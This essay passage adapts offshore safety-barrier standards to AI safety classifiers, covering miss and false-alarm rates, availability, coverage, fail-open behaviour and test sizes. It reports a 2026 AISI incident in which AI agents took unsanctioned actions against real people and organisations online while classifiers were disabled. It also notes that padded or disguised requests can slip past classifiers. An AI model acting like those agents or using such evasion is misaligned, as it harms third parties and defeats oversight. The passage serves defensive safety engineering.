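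Policy-reading classifiers nevertheless make the specification easier to verify in some respects. An inspector can read the exact text the model received, change one clause and run the test again. Disagreement between models can also point to a gap in the text. When Berlin and Swanda replaced paragraph definitions with detailed specifications, disagreement between pairs of models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations fell up to 57-fold. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models, disagreement with a much larger model about harassing intent fell from 15.3 to 2.8 conversations per 1,000. The researchers then checked a sample of the remaining disagreements between the strongest models. In most, the models had cited different provisions of the same document, and a person could decide between them only by applying a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user.

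Agreement between models may also come from shared biases, so it cannot replace the reference gas. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of samples for every pair of models it compared, including models from the same family. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret, so an inspector cannot rely on a sensible explanation to confirm that the classifier follows the policy.

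Old test results also become less useful when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers typically train and test a classifier under a single fixed policy, and proposes testing on policies the model has not seen. An operator that edits its policy every month would need to repeat its acceptance test each time. This is at least feasible with a classifier that reads the policy, because it does not need to be retrained first.

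### Setting the threshold

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, 100 of which violate the policy. At the chosen threshold, the classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Assume it scores every request, since requests that never reach it are a matter of availability.

The classifier catches 95 of the 100 violating requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Of roughly 1,095 flags in total, 95 are correct, which is about 9%. In general, if a share *p* of requests violates the policy, the miss rate is *m* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then:

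share of flags that are correct = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The base rate in this example is realistic for some harms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, indicated possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compared detecting them to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For signs of suicidal thinking or intent, the estimate was 0.05%. At that rate, a classifier with the same two error rates would be right in about 32% of its flags. The share of correct flags depends on the traffic as well as the classifier, so a performance standard should not use it as the only measure of either.

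Moving the threshold changes the result considerably. The second and third rows of this table use invented error rates to illustrate the trade-off.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Violating requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Higher | 30% | 0.01% | 70 | about 100 | 41% |
| Lower | 1% | 1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |

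Overall accuracy would hide all of this. A system that flagged nothing would classify 99.99% of requests correctly and stop none of the violations. Jev-Guard's reported accuracy of 93.72% on 7,033 test cases means about 440 errors. An operator would need to know how many were misses and how many were false alarms before applying the result to its own traffic.

Offshore engineers face a similar trade-off, because a low set point makes spurious shutdowns more likely, but their set point has a physical meaning. If the alarm sounds at a fifth of the concentration at which the gas can explode, the engineers know how much margin remains. A classifier threshold of 0.5 doesn't indicate a margin in this way, and the same threshold may produce different error rates after retraining. The standard should therefore specify the maximum miss and false alarm rates, and record the threshold as the setting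 that met them for a particular version of the model.

### Response time

Response time is easier to carry over because it is measured the same way for a valve and a server. Jev-Guard takes 58 milliseconds on average to classify an item, or 240 milliseconds when it also has to select the policy. *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster policy-reading design, reports that classifiers that wrote out their reasoning step by step were more than ten times slower than the alternative.

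A standard needs more than an average response time. The isolation standard sets a limit for every valve, with one stated exception, and a classifier's standard could likewise require a verdict on 99.9% of items within one second. It should also define when timing starts and stops, because the 58 milliseconds hardly matter if a flagged video then waits six hours for a reviewer.

Some systems allow content through while the check is still running. OpenAI considers gpt-oss-safeguard too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content, and has the same problem with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on. It uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes runs the assessment in the background so that users don't have to wait. When the assessment runs in the background, its response time determines how long harmful content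 remains available.

Checks on text during generation need a different kind of limit. A language model might write 20 words a second, with an output classifier that takes a quarter of a second to check the answer after every 100 words. If the text appears immediately, a user could see up to 105 words before the system stops it. The system could instead hold back each 100 words until the check is complete, but the user would then wait more than five seconds for the answer to begin. The performance standard might sensibly limit the number of unchecked words a user can see. Checking more often reduces that number, but the classifier may then have to judge a harmful answer that has only just begun.

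OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for images and for its video generator, Sora 2. Safety Reasoner evaluates the output in steps and blocks unsafe generations in real time.

### Choosing the action

At the threshold in the worked example, automatic blocking would refuse more than ten harmless requests for every violating one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. An operator might accept it for requests about making a nerve agent, but not for posts with coarse language.

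A false alarm does less harm when the classifier hands the conversation to another model, because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. The protection then depends on how well the second model responds. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated evaluation rated an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. A standard for hand-overs therefore needs requirements for both the classifier and the receiving model.

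Human review has limited capacity. If each decision takes two minutes, 1,095 flags a day take about 36 hours to review, which is nearly full-time work for five people. Demotion (showing a post to fewer people) needs no reviewer but leaves some of the harm in place. The standard for demotion should state how much it must reduce the post's reach. Logging a flag for investigators is weaker still. Berlin and Swanda suggest that a company might log every attempt at harassment, even when the model refused, so that its security team can look into repeat offenders. By PSA's definition, the log would be a barrier only if someone acted on it in time to stop or limit the harm.

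An operator can combine actions, much as a gas detection system has one set point for an alarm and another for a shutdown. For example, scores above 0.95 might lead to a block and scores between 0.5 and 0.95 to review. An operator can also add a second check. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier set to miss few violations, then has Safety Reasoner review what it flags. In the worked example, if a second model confirmed 95% of the correct flags and cleared 95% of the false ones, about 90 violating requests and 50 harmless ones would remain flagged, so 64% of the flags would be correct. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the second model may wrongly flag many of the same harmless requests as the first.

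### Critical operating parameters

NOPSEMA recommends identifying critical operating parameters for some control measures. These are quantities such as temperature and pressure, with upper and lower performance limits, and normal operation should stay safely inside those limits. The parameters are most useful where the operator depends on people to respond. The crew needs constant access to the limits and clear guidance on how to handle deviations, and the operator should investigate any breach.

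The length of the review queue is a close counterpart. If five reviewers can handle 1,100 items a day, a queue longer than that will delay decisions, and the operator can decide in advance whether to call in more reviewers or raise the threshold. The share of traffic the classifier flags is also worth monitoring. Someone should investigate if it suddenly drops from 1,100 flags per million to 300. The drop could mean that users are behaving better, the model is faulty or attackers have found a way around it.

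Limits on the content itself are less informative. An operator can record the languages, formats and lengths for which it has tested the classifier, and send anything outside that range to a different check. This removes some known causes of failure but not the main one, which is carefully chosen wording. A pressure vessel in good condition can be expected to hold at any pressure within its limits, whereas a classifier may handle thousands of short English requests correctly and then miss another that is carefully worded.

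### How functionality measures up

Judged by the yardstick, functionality carries over to classifiers in changed form. Every part meets the first condition, because a classifier's requirement also addresses what the barrier must do, how much and how fast. Response time and action also meet the second, since a tester can send a test request and check the log to see whether the system blocked the item and how quickly. The aim can be verified only against labels, so the standard has to name the version of the policy, the people or models that applied it, and how often they agreed.

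The third condition is the hardest to meet. Offshore, engineers who know the valves close within 60 seconds can estimate how much gas will escape and how large a fire it could feed. A classifier that meets its requirement will stop a known share of the items its labellers would call violations, if the traffic resembles the test data. To estimate the harm prevented, the operator must also assume that the policy describes the harm correctly.

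## How often the classifier is ready (availability)

The 98% availability of NOPSEMA's firewater pump comes from dividing the hours when the pump was running or on standby by the 8,760 hours in a year:

availability = 8,585 / 8,760 = 98%

The pump was broken or under repair for the other 175 hours, about a week. Standby counts as available because a firewater pump normally sits idle until there is a fire.

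The availability percentage measures only whether a barrier is ready, and a classifier that is ready can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier was available but missed a real threat because it gave the threat a score of 0.34, below the threshold of 0.5. If the server had been down when the threat arrived, there would have been no score, and the failure would count against availability instead of the miss rate. An operator that confuses the two might retrain a good model instead of adding a second server.

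However, the definition requires the barrier to be capable of performing its function, and a running server may not be. Suppose an engineer types a threshold of 5 instead of 0.5. No score can exceed 1, so the system answers every request promptly but flags nothing. A monitor that only checks for a response would show 100% availability. A better check is to send a test item known to be violating and confirm that the system acts on it. NOPSEMA wants function tests to be frequent enough to detect failures. That might mean once a week for a pump, but engineers can test a classifier every minute with very little compute.

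### Six ways to be unready

| Cause | What happens | What the operator is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Service outage | The server or its connection fails | A burst of errors |
| Timeout | The verdict arrives after the time limit | A few slow responses, easily overlooked |
| Overload | Traffic exceeds capacity and timeouts multiply | Delays at busy times |
| Configuration error | A wrong file or setting disables a working model | Errors, or nothing at all |
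| Unconnected route | A product never sends its traffic to the classifier | Nothing |
| Deliberate switching off | Someone disables the classifier for a test or a customer | A log entry, if the operator keeps one |

Timeouts can be serious even when the server never goes down. If 0.2% of a million daily requests run past the time limit, 2,000 requests a day get no verdict. Long inputs are probably overrepresented among them, since they usually take longer to score, and someone who discovers this could pad a harmful request with filler to make it time out.

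Overload often builds up gradually. NOPSEMA describes a facility that keeps adding emergency electrical systems until the original back-up power supply can no longer carry them all. A company can overload a classifier in the same way by connecting one new product after another to it. Overload during a crisis falls under survivability rather than availability.

False alarms give people a reason to switch a classifier off. On Microsoft's support forum, one customer complained of a wrongly blocked prompt and asked to have the moderation requirement removed because its legitimate work involved sensitive material. Another customer replied in May 2026 that Microsoft had refused its application for modified guardrails. The approval process protects availability, although it may frustrate customers with a good reason for applying.

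### Hours and demands

NOPSEMA also describes availability as the probability that the barrier is ready when needed. This equals the percentage of time the barrier is ready only if the need is equally likely to arise at any hour, so NOPSEMA advises operators to judge availability against the time when the barrier is required. For example, an emergency light's battery should last at least as long as people will need the light.

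Demands on a classifier can bunch together. Take the earlier system, which receives 100 violating requests a day, or 36,500 a year. Suppose it is down for 1% of the year, about 88 hours. If violating requests arrived evenly, 365 of them would meet no classifier. If the outage coincided with 5% of the year's violating requests, the number would be 1,825. The classifier would then have 99% availability by time and 95% by demand:

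availability by demand = 1 − (violating items that arrive while the classifier is unready / all violating items meant for it)

The difference can also go the other way, since an outage at a quiet hour might affect hardly any violating requests. But there are reasons to expect the worse case. Servers tend to fail when traffic is heaviest, and a person who notices that harmful requests are getting through has an incentive to send more.

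Availability by time and the share of requests that received a verdict within the limit are both easy to measure. Availability by demand is harder because the classifier was unavailable when the violations it should have identified arrived. An operator that keeps the unchecked requests can run the classifier on them later and have people confirm the flags. If this finds 95 violations and the miss rate is 5%, about 100 probably arrived. Storing these requests reduces users' privacy. Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, so a business that uses its filters would have to keep its own copies.

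### Coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant traffic that the operator sends to the classifier. It needs a separate figure from availability, because a classifier can be ready all year even if some products are never connected to it. An unconnected product causes no outage, so it doesn't change the availability percentage.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifiers that check both the user's prompt and the model's answer in Azure OpenAI, a service that lets businesses use AI models in their own products. The classifiers cover all models that Azure sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A business that transcribes calls with Whisper therefore has to arrange its own check on the transcripts.

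Other gaps depend on how the developer builds the product. Microsoft offers a detector for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside a document. The detector works only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends in the prompt. A developer who leaves out the markers has no working detector, even when Microsoft's servers are running.

Coverage also does not measure how well the classifier handles what it receives. In an earlier version of its documentation, Microsoft listed eight languages in which it had trained and tested its main text filters, and warned that quality might vary in others. A message in Polish, which was not on the list, would have counted as covered because the filter scored it, but the miss rate for English might not have applied.

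The three factors multiply, provided each refers to violating items:

share of violating items flagged = coverage × availability by demand × (1 − miss rate)

With coverage of 90%, availability by demand of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the system flags about 81% of violating items. The year's 36,500 violating requests divide as follows:

| What happens to the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Never sent to the classifier | 3,650 |
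| Sent while the classifier was unready | about 1,640 |
| Scored but missed | about 1,560 |
| Flagged | about 29,650 |

Misclassification causes less than a quarter of the failures in this invented example. Halving the miss rate would catch about 780 more requests, while connecting the missing route would catch about 3,300 more if the classifier worked as well there as elsewhere.

Offshore, coverage usually concerns physical space, and operators treat it as part of functionality. NOPSEMA's *Damage, loss or removal of a technical or other control measure* (2025) gives the example of a test in which blocked nozzles reduced the area that firewater could reach. The system no longer met its standard, so the operator had to notify the regulator. An inspector can find dry nozzles by walking around the deck, but finding a software route that bypasses the classifier is harder, and the operator needs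 an up-to-date inventory of every way content can enter or leave the system.

### Fail open and fail closed

An operator also has to decide whether the system lets content through (fails open) or holds it back (fails closed) when the classifier returns no result.

Offshore engineers use "fail open" and "fail closed" to describe a valve's position after a failure, and designers choose whichever position is safe. Blowdown valves normally fail open to release pressure. The valve in a high-integrity pressure protection system, which shields pipes and equipment from excessive pressure, has to fail closed. The terms can cause confusion when applied to classifiers, because a classifier that fails open leaves the user or the public without its protection.

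Azure's filters fail open. If they are down or too slow, Microsoft tells developers, "your request still completes without content filtering." The response has the same success code as a normal answer but includes the error message "The contents are not filtered." Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. They can then withhold the answer, so that the product as a whole fails closed. Developers who skip the check may pass on unfiltered answers without knowing it.

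The same service can react differently to different faults. A faulty filter setting stopped the service for some Microsoft customers, who described an error about an invalid content filter policy in a support thread from April 2026. They got the service working again by replacing the filter, and a Microsoft employee then recommended this to others as a way to reduce downtime. A performance standard should therefore specify the response to each kind of fault, including a bad configuration.

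At the traffic levels given earlier, a one-hour outage affects about 41,700 requests, around four of which violate the policy. Failing open lets those four through. Failing closed stops them but also holds back more than 41,000 harmless requests, as many as the classifier would wrongly flag in about six weeks of normal operation. Few operators would accept that to stop coarse language, but many would to stop help with a nerve agent, particularly if users only had to wait an hour and try again.

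An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows the harm that failing closed can do. Cloudflare's classifier looks for bots rather than harmful content, but it also scores every request, and customers use the scores to decide which bots may visit their sites. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 put duplicate entries into a file that the classifier needs. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, which then failed.

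According to ilert, Cloudflare's newer system returned errors, so visitors could not reach the sites. The older system kept traffic moving but gave every request a bot score of zero. This default looked like a real score, so customers' rules blocked legitimate visitors. On a moderation system where zero means harmless, the same default would have let everything through without an error message.

The failures began at 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare had resolved the core problems by 14:30, according to Converge Digest. Three hours and ten minutes is about 0.04% of a year, so annual availability by time would still be 99.96%, which gives little idea of how disruptive the outage was.

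Operators also have intermediate options. A platform can hold new posts in a queue until the classifier recovers, fall back on an older and simpler model, or fail closed for its most dangerous categories and open for the rest. Each option needs testing in advance, since an untested fallback may not work when needed.

### Facebook's demotion failure

A past case from Facebook shows that a barrier can be unavailable for months while much of the system around it keeps working. Facebook demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules, posts that its AI systems suspect of violations but that still need human review, and posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation.

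In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in users' News Feeds. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which is based on an internal report, the system was distributing posts from repeat offenders instead of suppressing them, raising their views by as much as 30% worldwide. It also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

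According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019, before the surge, but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. The Verge and Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, both give the duration as six months, but October to 11 March is at most a little over five. Nobody outside the company can calculate availability from these accounts. Meta, Facebook's owner, said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which suggests that demotion worked for at least part of the period.

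The size of the failure is also disputed. According to the internal report, as much as half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". Meta's spokesperson, quoted by TechHQ, said that the bug affected "only a very small number of views" because most posts were never eligible for demotion. The two statements may be compatible, since the first appears to count views at risk and the second views that changed. Neither measures availability by demand, which would be the share of posts due for demotion that Facebook actually demoted.

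Meta also said that the bug did not affect content that met its threshold for deletion. The failure was in the action that should have followed a flag, so a check of the classifiers alone could have missed it. Engineers discovered the problem when views of misinformation rose. The company might have found it sooner by regularly testing the whole chain, for example by following a sample of posts marked for demotion and checking whether their reach fell.

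### Working with an impaired barrier

Offshore operators also sometimes have to keep working while they repair faulty barriers. NOPSEMA regulates this through the performance standard. Under its 2025 guidance, an operator must notify the regulator when a safety-critical measure is damaged, lost, removed or otherwise impaired and so cannot meet its performance standard, unless the standard explicitly allows the impairment.

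Suppose an installation has two firewater pumps, each able to supply all the water needed, and the standard requires both to be available at all times. If one fails to start in a weekly test, the operator must notify NOPSEMA, even though the other could still supply enough water to fight a fire. Planned maintenance on one pump can be an exception only if the standard describes and justifies it and sets conditions such as a time limit.

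A standard may be more lenient for gas detectors. In NOPSEMA's example, the standard allows one dangerous failure in each fire zone because the designers included enough spare detectors. The operator does not have to report the first failure, but would have had to if the standard had not described this redundancy.

NOPSEMA's *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025) covers what to do after a barrier fails. The crew can stop or limit the work so that the remaining barriers are sufficient, or bring in temporary substitutes after a proper assessment. NOPSEMA recommends writing rules for foreseeable failures in advance, because people assessing the risk after a failure are likely to be under pressure to keep producing. The person in charge can shut down without waiting for an assessment.

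NOPSEMA's preferred substitute is shutting down the affected equipment, followed by an engineering solution, then restrictions on the work. Having a person monitor a normally automatic function is the last resort, because people fail more often than automated systems. The assessment must also include other impairments on the facility. An operator cannot justify continuing without effective substitutes on the grounds that an accident is unlikely, or use a temporary assessment to cover a permanent fault. NOPSEMA also says the assessment is not a means to justify a decision to continue.

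These rules would suit a classifier fairly well. Its standard could allow ten minutes without the main model during an update, provided the previous version took over. If an outage lasted longer, the operator might switch off image generation or restrict new accounts. Hiring people to read everything would rarely work, since even one hour's traffic in the earlier example is more than 41,000 requests.

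### Test runs with the classifiers off

Offshore crews sometimes inhibit a barrier, which means deliberately blocking its action, for example to test a gas detector without shutting down the whole platform. AI evaluators have a similar reason to switch off safety classifiers, because a blocked request shows little about what the underlying model can do.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured the hacking ability of seven models in 122 runs. It deliberately ran the tests with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled and internet access enabled. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in ten of the runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Its investigation found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI stresses that the models are not available to the public in this configuration.

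The classifiers are meant to prevent misuse of the models, so it is uncertain how many of these actions they would have blocked. Offshore practice is a more useful comparison for the protection that remained once they were off. The tests ran without classifiers and with an open internet connection, and under NOPSEMA's approach someone should have assessed these two relaxations together. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. NOPSEMA likewise tells operators to reassess planned substitutes when they come to use them.

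The substitutes were also weak in places. The agents ran in a sandbox, which isolated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of it. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring detected it only on the last day. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which NOPSEMA ranks last among substitutes.

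AISI has since begun adding finer control over network access and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Offshore, such measures would ideally be in place before anyone inhibited the barrier. An evaluator's performance standard could allow classifiers to be switched off only once these measures are in place, with a time limit and a named person who approves each exception.

### Availability by the yardstick

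Offshore, availability means that a barrier is ready when needed. The criterion applies clearly to classifiers if the operator measures it over the occasions when the classifier is needed. The operator can check it with frequent test items and a log of requests that received no verdict, although the figure for violating items will be an estimate.

Availability can be used to estimate risk for a classifier, as it is for an offshore barrier. If a firewater pump is unavailable for 2% of demands, engineers expect it to be out of service in about one fire in fifty. If a classifier has 95% availability by demand and fails open, about one in twenty of the violating items meant for it will pass unchecked. Availability by time supports the same estimate only if outages and violations are unrelated, which an operator should not assume. If the system fails closed, violating items stay blocked and the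 5% measures lost service.

The standard therefore needs to state what happens during an outage and include a separate figure for coverage. Unavailability accounts for only part of the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a barrier does not perform its function when needed. The rest comes from classifiers that are running normally but give the wrong answer.

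## How often a working classifier fails (reliability)

Mean time between failures is a suitable measure of reliability as NOPSEMA defines it. If a firewater pump fails on average once every 1,000 running hours, and a failure is equally likely at any moment, the chance that it runs through a ten-hour fire without failing is about 99%.

A shutdown valve needs a different measure, because it can seize months before an emergency without anyone noticing. For standby equipment like this, engineers calculate the average probability of failure on demand.

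### The offshore calculation

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university course slides, derive the measure from two quantities. One is λ, the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden, and the other is τ, the time between tests. They assume that failures occur at a constant rate and that the valve is as good as new after each test. The chance that it has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when the number is small. This chance climbs from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one, so the average is half of that:

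average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

Suppose a valve has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours). If an emergency happens at a random moment, the chance that the valve is stuck is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. Testing every six months would halve that chance.

Most tests find no failures. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, at twice this failure rate, a single component tested every year would pass about 56 tests before its first failure. Testing at an installation with 25 such components would reveal a failure about every second year.

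Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the 0.0044 is itself an average unavailability. It means that the valve cannot close for an average of 38 hours a year, although nobody knows which hours. *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration*, a paper on subsea safety systems, describes the measure in the same way. For a standby valve, then, reliability on demand and availability are nearly the same number. The main difference is whether the crew knows about the downtime. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a safety valve in a subsea well has eight hidden failures per million hours and is tested every six months. Repairs take one month because they require a rig. The hidden failures contribute about 0.0175 by the formula. If the well keeps producing during repairs, the known downtime adds another 0.0058.

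The formula also works for some classifier faults. If a mistake like the mistyped threshold happened twice a year on average and the operator sent test items only once a week, the classifier would be useless about 1.9% of the time without the operator knowing. With a test item every minute, that figure would be negligible. But these faults count against availability, and a classifier without any of them still misses violating items.

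### Why the formula does not cover misses

The case against using λτ/2 for misses has four premises:

1. The formula describes failures that arrive at random times, stay hidden and accumulate until a test finds them.
2. A classifier does not wear out while its model and threshold stay the same.
3. A classifier that misses an item will usually miss the same item again.
4. Whether the classifier fails on a demand therefore depends on which item arrives, and the time since the last test makes no difference.

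If these are right, the classifier's failure probability is an average over the violating items people send, so it changes when those items change.

It is fairly safe to say that a classifier does not wear out the way valves corrode and seals harden, because its weights do not change with use. The servers running it do age, but a dead server returns no verdict and so counts as unavailable. A hardware fault could in principle alter a weight in memory, but restoring the original file would correct it.

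Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time. A classifier that writes out its reasoning may choose some words at random and reach a different verdict on a second attempt. An output classifier may also seem inconsistent when a user repeats a request, because the language model writes a different answer each time and the classifier is scoring new text.

For a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same item, the miss rate is:

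miss rate = sum over all violating items of (share of traffic × 1 if the classifier misses the item, 0 if it flags it)

The classifier will either always miss a given item or always catch it, so chance affects only which items people send. In an invented example, violating requests fall into three kinds, each with its own miss rate.

| Kind of violating request | Miss rate | Share in January | Share in June |
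|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Other languages | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Deliberately disguised | 80% | 2% | 30% |
| All violating requests | – | 5% missed | 27% missed |

The classifier is identical in both months, but it misses more than five times as large a share of the violations in June.

Frequent tests lower a valve's probability of failure because the crew repairs the valve whenever they find it stuck. When a test reveals that a classifier misses a request, the miss remains until engineers retrain the model, and retraining is not equivalent to repairing a valve. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, treats changed software as a new item. The retrained model may catch the missed request but miss others that the old one caught, so nobody can assume it is "as good as new".

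### Random and systematic failure

A safety engineer might reply that none of this is unique to classifiers. Ordinary software doesn't wear out either, and engineers have long estimated its reliability.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, supports the reply by distinguishing two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time because some part has degraded. A systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes both definitions on a mailing list for safety engineers and finds them mystifying, partly because stray radiation can flip a bit in memory without anything having degraded. According to a note in the standard, which Morgan also quotes, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware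 failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones.

IEC 61508 counts all software failures as systematic, but *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that statistics still have a place in the analysis of software, contrary to what some people conclude. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on that input, but the inputs may arrive at random. The failures then also arrive at random, and engineers can estimate how often they occur. As in the January and June example, this reasoning shows that an average over inputs can be a legitimate probability.

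The reply is less successful as a defence of λτ/2. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, from the same set of chapters, separates software that is unavailable from software that starts correctly and produces the wrong result. The standard defines average probability of failure on demand as mean unavailability, so a wrong result contributes nothing to it. The classifier's full probability of failure on demand combines the two. With the earlier figures of 95% availability by demand and a 5% miss rate:

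probability of failure on demand = 5% + (95% × 5%) = 9.75%

Offshore methods make some allowance for failures unrelated to ageing. A note in IEC 61508 describes failures that the demand itself causes, which have a fixed probability per demand and which tests cannot detect. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), written for the oil and gas industry, lists "test independent failures" separately from the probability of failure on demand. The gas detector with the unsuitable sample tube is an example of a systematic failure offshore, because the same delay would have recurred whenever that substance leaked. Classifier misses are much more like this fault than like a seized valve.

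Experts disagree about whether to put numbers on such failures. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probabilities to systematic failures. It instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of how suitable an item is for a safety function at a given level. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help find the design problems behind the failures.

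The second half of that objection is sound, because an engineer cannot learn from a 1% miss rate which requests get through or why. Somebody has to read the misses. The first half seems too strong for classifiers, whose makers can collect thousands of test items and count the errors. The hard part is finding test items that represent what people will send later.

International guidance on AI in safety systems is still developing. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, states that the performance of functions built with machine learning is difficult to guarantee. It covers random hardware failure separately from limited test coverage, drift and changes in the environment. Nemko, a certification company, describes the report as guidance without mandatory requirements and a foundation for a forthcoming specification, TS 22440. ISO/IEC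 registered the specification's part on requirements as a project in May 2024. A draft of the third part, which contains examples, was still at the committee stage when ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on 11 April 2026.

### The frequency of demands

IEC 61508 also sets separate targets for rare and frequent demands, which matters for classifiers. For functions that face a demand less than about once a year, it defines four safety integrity levels by probability of failure on demand. The lowest level covers 1% to 10% and the next covers 0.1% to 1%, so the valve, at 0.0044 (0.44%), would be in the second. A classifier's 5% miss rate is within the lowest level's range, but that range applies only to functions with rare demands.

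That comparison uses the wrong targets, because the classifier in the earlier example faces 100 violating requests a day. For demands that frequent, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even its lowest level permits no more than one in 100,000 hours. The classifier misses five requests a day, or about one every five hours, which is roughly 20,000 times the limit.

A single missed request is usually much less dangerous than a shutdown valve that stays open in a fire, so this does not prove the classifier is useless. But an operator should multiply the miss rate by the number of violating requests before deciding whether the rate is acceptable. The same 5% miss rate would mean one miss every 20 years on average if only one violating request arrived each year.

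### When the inputs change

An unchanged classifier can become less reliable when users adopt new slang, a news event prompts a new kind of threat, the company launches its product in another country, or people rewrite posts that were blocked. These events change the mix of violating items, which can raise the miss rate. A rise in the number of violating items alone does not change the miss rate, because the rate is a share of those items.

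If the operator has measured a miss rate for each kind of item and can track how the mix is changing, it can update the overall rate with the same arithmetic as in the table. This works for languages and formats, which software can identify easily. It does not work well for disguised requests, because a classifier cannot count the ones it fails to recognise. A table based on last year's items will also omit any kinds that have appeared since.

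Monitoring the number of flags helps only a little. Suppose the 100 violating requests a day shift from the January mix to the June mix. The classifier would catch about 73 instead of 95, so the daily total of flags would fall from roughly 1,095 to 1,073. Few people would notice that among the 1,000 false alarms. To find what the classifier missed, the operator has to label some of the traffic it passed, or rely on user reports and investigations.

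An operator therefore still needs a test interval, but it should depend on how quickly the inputs change, rather than on how quickly the equipment fails, as it does for a valve. A spam filter for one small forum might go a year between full tests. A classifier for a popular chatbot might need new test items every week, because repeating an old test on an unchanged model will produce the same result.

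### How many tests are enough

Suppose the classifier catches every item in a test. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because the test could have happened to include only easy items. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

upper bound on the miss rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 / *n*

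A classifier with a true miss rate of 1%, for example, has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row is an exact calculation because the rule is too rough for so few tests. The same row applies to the back-up example from SINTEF, where ten successful checks would still be compatible with a mechanism that fails a quarter of the time. The bound rises if the test finds misses, and one miss in 300 tests gives an upper bound of about 1.6%.

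The rule holds only if the test items are a random sample of the violating items that the classifier will face, and their labels are correct. Harmless items don't count towards *n*, however many the classifier handles correctly.

When violations are rare, random sampling requires people to read a very large number of requests. In the earlier system, 100 requests in a million violate the policy, so people would have to read about 30 million requests to collect 3,000 violating ones. Sampling only requests the classifier flagged would take much less reading, but it would leave out every violation the classifier missed, so the measured miss rate would be zero regardless of the true rate.

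Operators can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from accounts with a bad record or conversations that another model flags as suspicious, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how well they know each item's chance of being selected. They can also write test items themselves or easily generate large numbers of them with a language model. But if 3,000 test items are rephrasings of 30 originals, and the classifier treats all versions of an original alike, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer to 10% than to 0.1%.

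An average can also hide a weak category. If 8% of the 3,000 items are in languages other than English, a perfect score on those 240 items only puts an upper bound of about 1.25% on their miss rate. An operator that wants to measure the miss rate for each language needs enough items in each.

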